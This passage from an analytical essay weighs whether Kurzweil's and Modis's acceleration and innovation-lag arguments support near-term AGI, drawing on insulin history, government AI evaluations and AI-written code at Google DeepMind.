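Milestones since 2005 have not settled whether shrinking lags show that AGI is near. According to Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none appeared. His logistic curve put the next one in about 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 15 years after the first exponential forecast and ten years before the logistic one.

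Modis still expects the pace to slow, with the next group of milestones around 2050. His own table shows no slowdown yet, as the last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The decline he predicts comes from the curve he chose, which fits the data with an R² of 0.98. But a good fit to the rising part of a curve is little evidence about when it will fall.

Modis has also made forecasts that were too cautious. In 2005 he expected American Internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put it at around 92% and still rising. They criticize both men for fitting one kind of curve to very different processes. A population share has a natural maximum of 100%, but nobody knows the maximum for technical progress as a whole. A forecaster who chooses between an S-curve and an exponential is therefore assuming either that progress has a ceiling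 or that no ceiling is close enough to matter.

### How much progress does AGI need?

Even if progress keeps doubling every decade, predicting when AGI will arrive requires an estimate of how much progress it needs. Kurzweil had such an estimate for self-replicating nanomachines. In a debate, a Nobel laureate said they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted this as a reasonable measure of the work required at the current rate of progress and converted it to 25 years.

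The next table shows the results for four possible distances, counting from 2005 and assuming that progress speeds up smoothly. The last column uses a doubling time of 60 years, which is close to the halving time of the line through Kurzweil's six products.

| Progress needed for AGI, in years at the 2005 rate | Arrival if progress doubles every 10 years | Arrival if progress doubles every 60 years |
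|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2027 | 2044 |
| 100 | 2035 | 2071 |
| 500 | 2057 | 2171 |
| 1,000 | 2066 | 2224 |

At Kurzweil's rate, a large error in the estimated distance to AGI has little effect on when it arrives. If AGI requires 1,000 years of progress instead of 100, it arrives only 31 years later. This is a strength of his argument, since nobody knows the distance well. At the slower rate, the same error delays AGI by 153 years.

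But a lag chart doesn't help anyone choose a row of the table. A lag measures how long people take to develop or adopt an invention after the discovery behind it. Even Lynn's incubation period begins only after a basic discovery and a proof of feasibility. If researchers are still missing an idea that AGI requires, the lags on these charts don't include the time they will take to find it.

Insulin shows how different the two periods can be. In 1889 Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski found that a dog became diabetic when they removed its pancreas. Researchers spent the next three decades trying to extract the missing substance in a usable form. Frederick Banting and Charles Best obtained a working extract in Toronto in 1921, doctors treated the first patient in January 1922, and American pharmacies were selling insulin by the end of 1923. The lag from working extract to first sale was about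 two years. A doctor in 1910 who remembered how fast hospitals had taken up X-rays could have predicted that insulin would spread quickly once somebody made it, but could not have inferred that it was 11 years away.

A defender might reply that better tools shorten searches as well as development, and they probably do in many fields. To show this, a researcher would have to list problems that people were trying to solve at various dates, including those still unsolved, and record how long each solution took. Lynn, Young and Kurzweil all started from inventions that succeeded.

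### Where do Kurzweil's AI dates come from?

Kurzweil has a better argument than the lag chart for his dates, 2029 for AGI and 2045 for a singularity that, according to TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022), he expects to multiply intelligence a billionfold. He reasons from the two resources that he thinks a machine needs to match a brain:

- **Hardware.** He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.
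- **Software.** In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Because brain scans were improving exponentially, he expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

In Drum's simpler version of the hardware argument, a $1,000 computer had the power of an insect's brain in 2005 and would match a human brain after a billionfold increase, in about twenty years. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, which would take thirty years at one doubling a year. To fit into twenty years, the doublings would have to average eight months each. Kurzweil does expect doubling times to keep shrinking, but the date depends heavily on how much they shrink.

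Comparing chips with neurons is also, as Kelly says, very crude. Nobody knew exactly how much computing power was needed to do a brain's work, and a powerful computer without the right program is not intelligent. Kurzweil saw that software was a problem, which is why he included brain models. He was largely wrong about where the software would come from, since AI developers made most of their progress by training large neural networks on data, with little help from detailed copies of brain regions. But he was right that computing power would matter most, because the developers needed an enormous amount of it.

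Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, also depends on computing. He sets it in his chapter on matching the brain's computational capacity, and Modis, who rejects the forecast, agrees that the date depends strongly on the growth of computing power.

The AI dates depend little on the lag chart. If the telephone had reached a quarter of Americans in seven years, as the web did, the chart would show much less acceleration, but computers would be just as powerful and the argument for 2029 would be unchanged. The chart supports a more general claim, that new methods arrive in time to replace exhausted ones. Kurzweil needs that claim because he expects chips to reach physical limits. But how quickly families bought telephones and computers is weak evidence that engineers will find a successor to the silicon chip.

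### Can a weak argument lead to a true forecast?

A forecast can come true even if the argument for it was poor. Fisher and Severini describe, for example, how the historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, early in the twentieth century. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. AI was advancing very fast in 2025, but Adams could not have had good reason to expect that from coal output in 1904.

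The failure of the lag argument is not evidence that AGI is far away. Drum rejected the milestone chart but agreed with Kurzweil that trends in hardware and software lead to intelligent machines. Judging whether AGI is near requires looking at AI itself.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the British government's tests of more than 30 advanced AI systems. The researchers found that AI was matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. They consider it plausible that this trend will lead in the coming years to systems widely accepted as AGI.

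By late 2026, AI was also doing much of the work of building AI. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The share of code changes done mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, by which he meant that AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

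Both statements can be true, because AI may do much of the work on each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if each advance takes more work than the last. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so more computing power may explain some of the recent gains. Even so, whether AI speeds up AI research is a much better guide to the date of AGI than how long radio took to spread.

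Surveys of AI researchers also provide dates for AGI, but they may not be independent of the acceleration argument. Fisher and Severini note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in 2014 and relied instead on expert surveys, which pointed to human-level AI by about mid-century. They suspect that ideas about the singularity had already influenced many of the respondents. About 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the poll.

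### How soon would the effects follow?

Innovation lags are more useful for estimating how long AGI would take to change the economy once it existed. If AGI arrived as software for phones and computers people already own, many could start using it within months. As with generative AI, though, wide early use would not mean that people relied on it for much of their work.

New products designed by an AGI would take longer. Lynn's post-war innovations spent an average of five years in development. An AGI might do the design work in days, so five years would be too long an estimate for that stage. It could do less to shorten the time patients take to respond to a new drug in a trial, or the time builders take to put up a factory. A forecaster should therefore work out which stages of the old lags depended on scarce human thought. Past lags are still a reasonable first estimate for delays that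 came from physical tests, official approval or customers waiting for their old machines to wear out.
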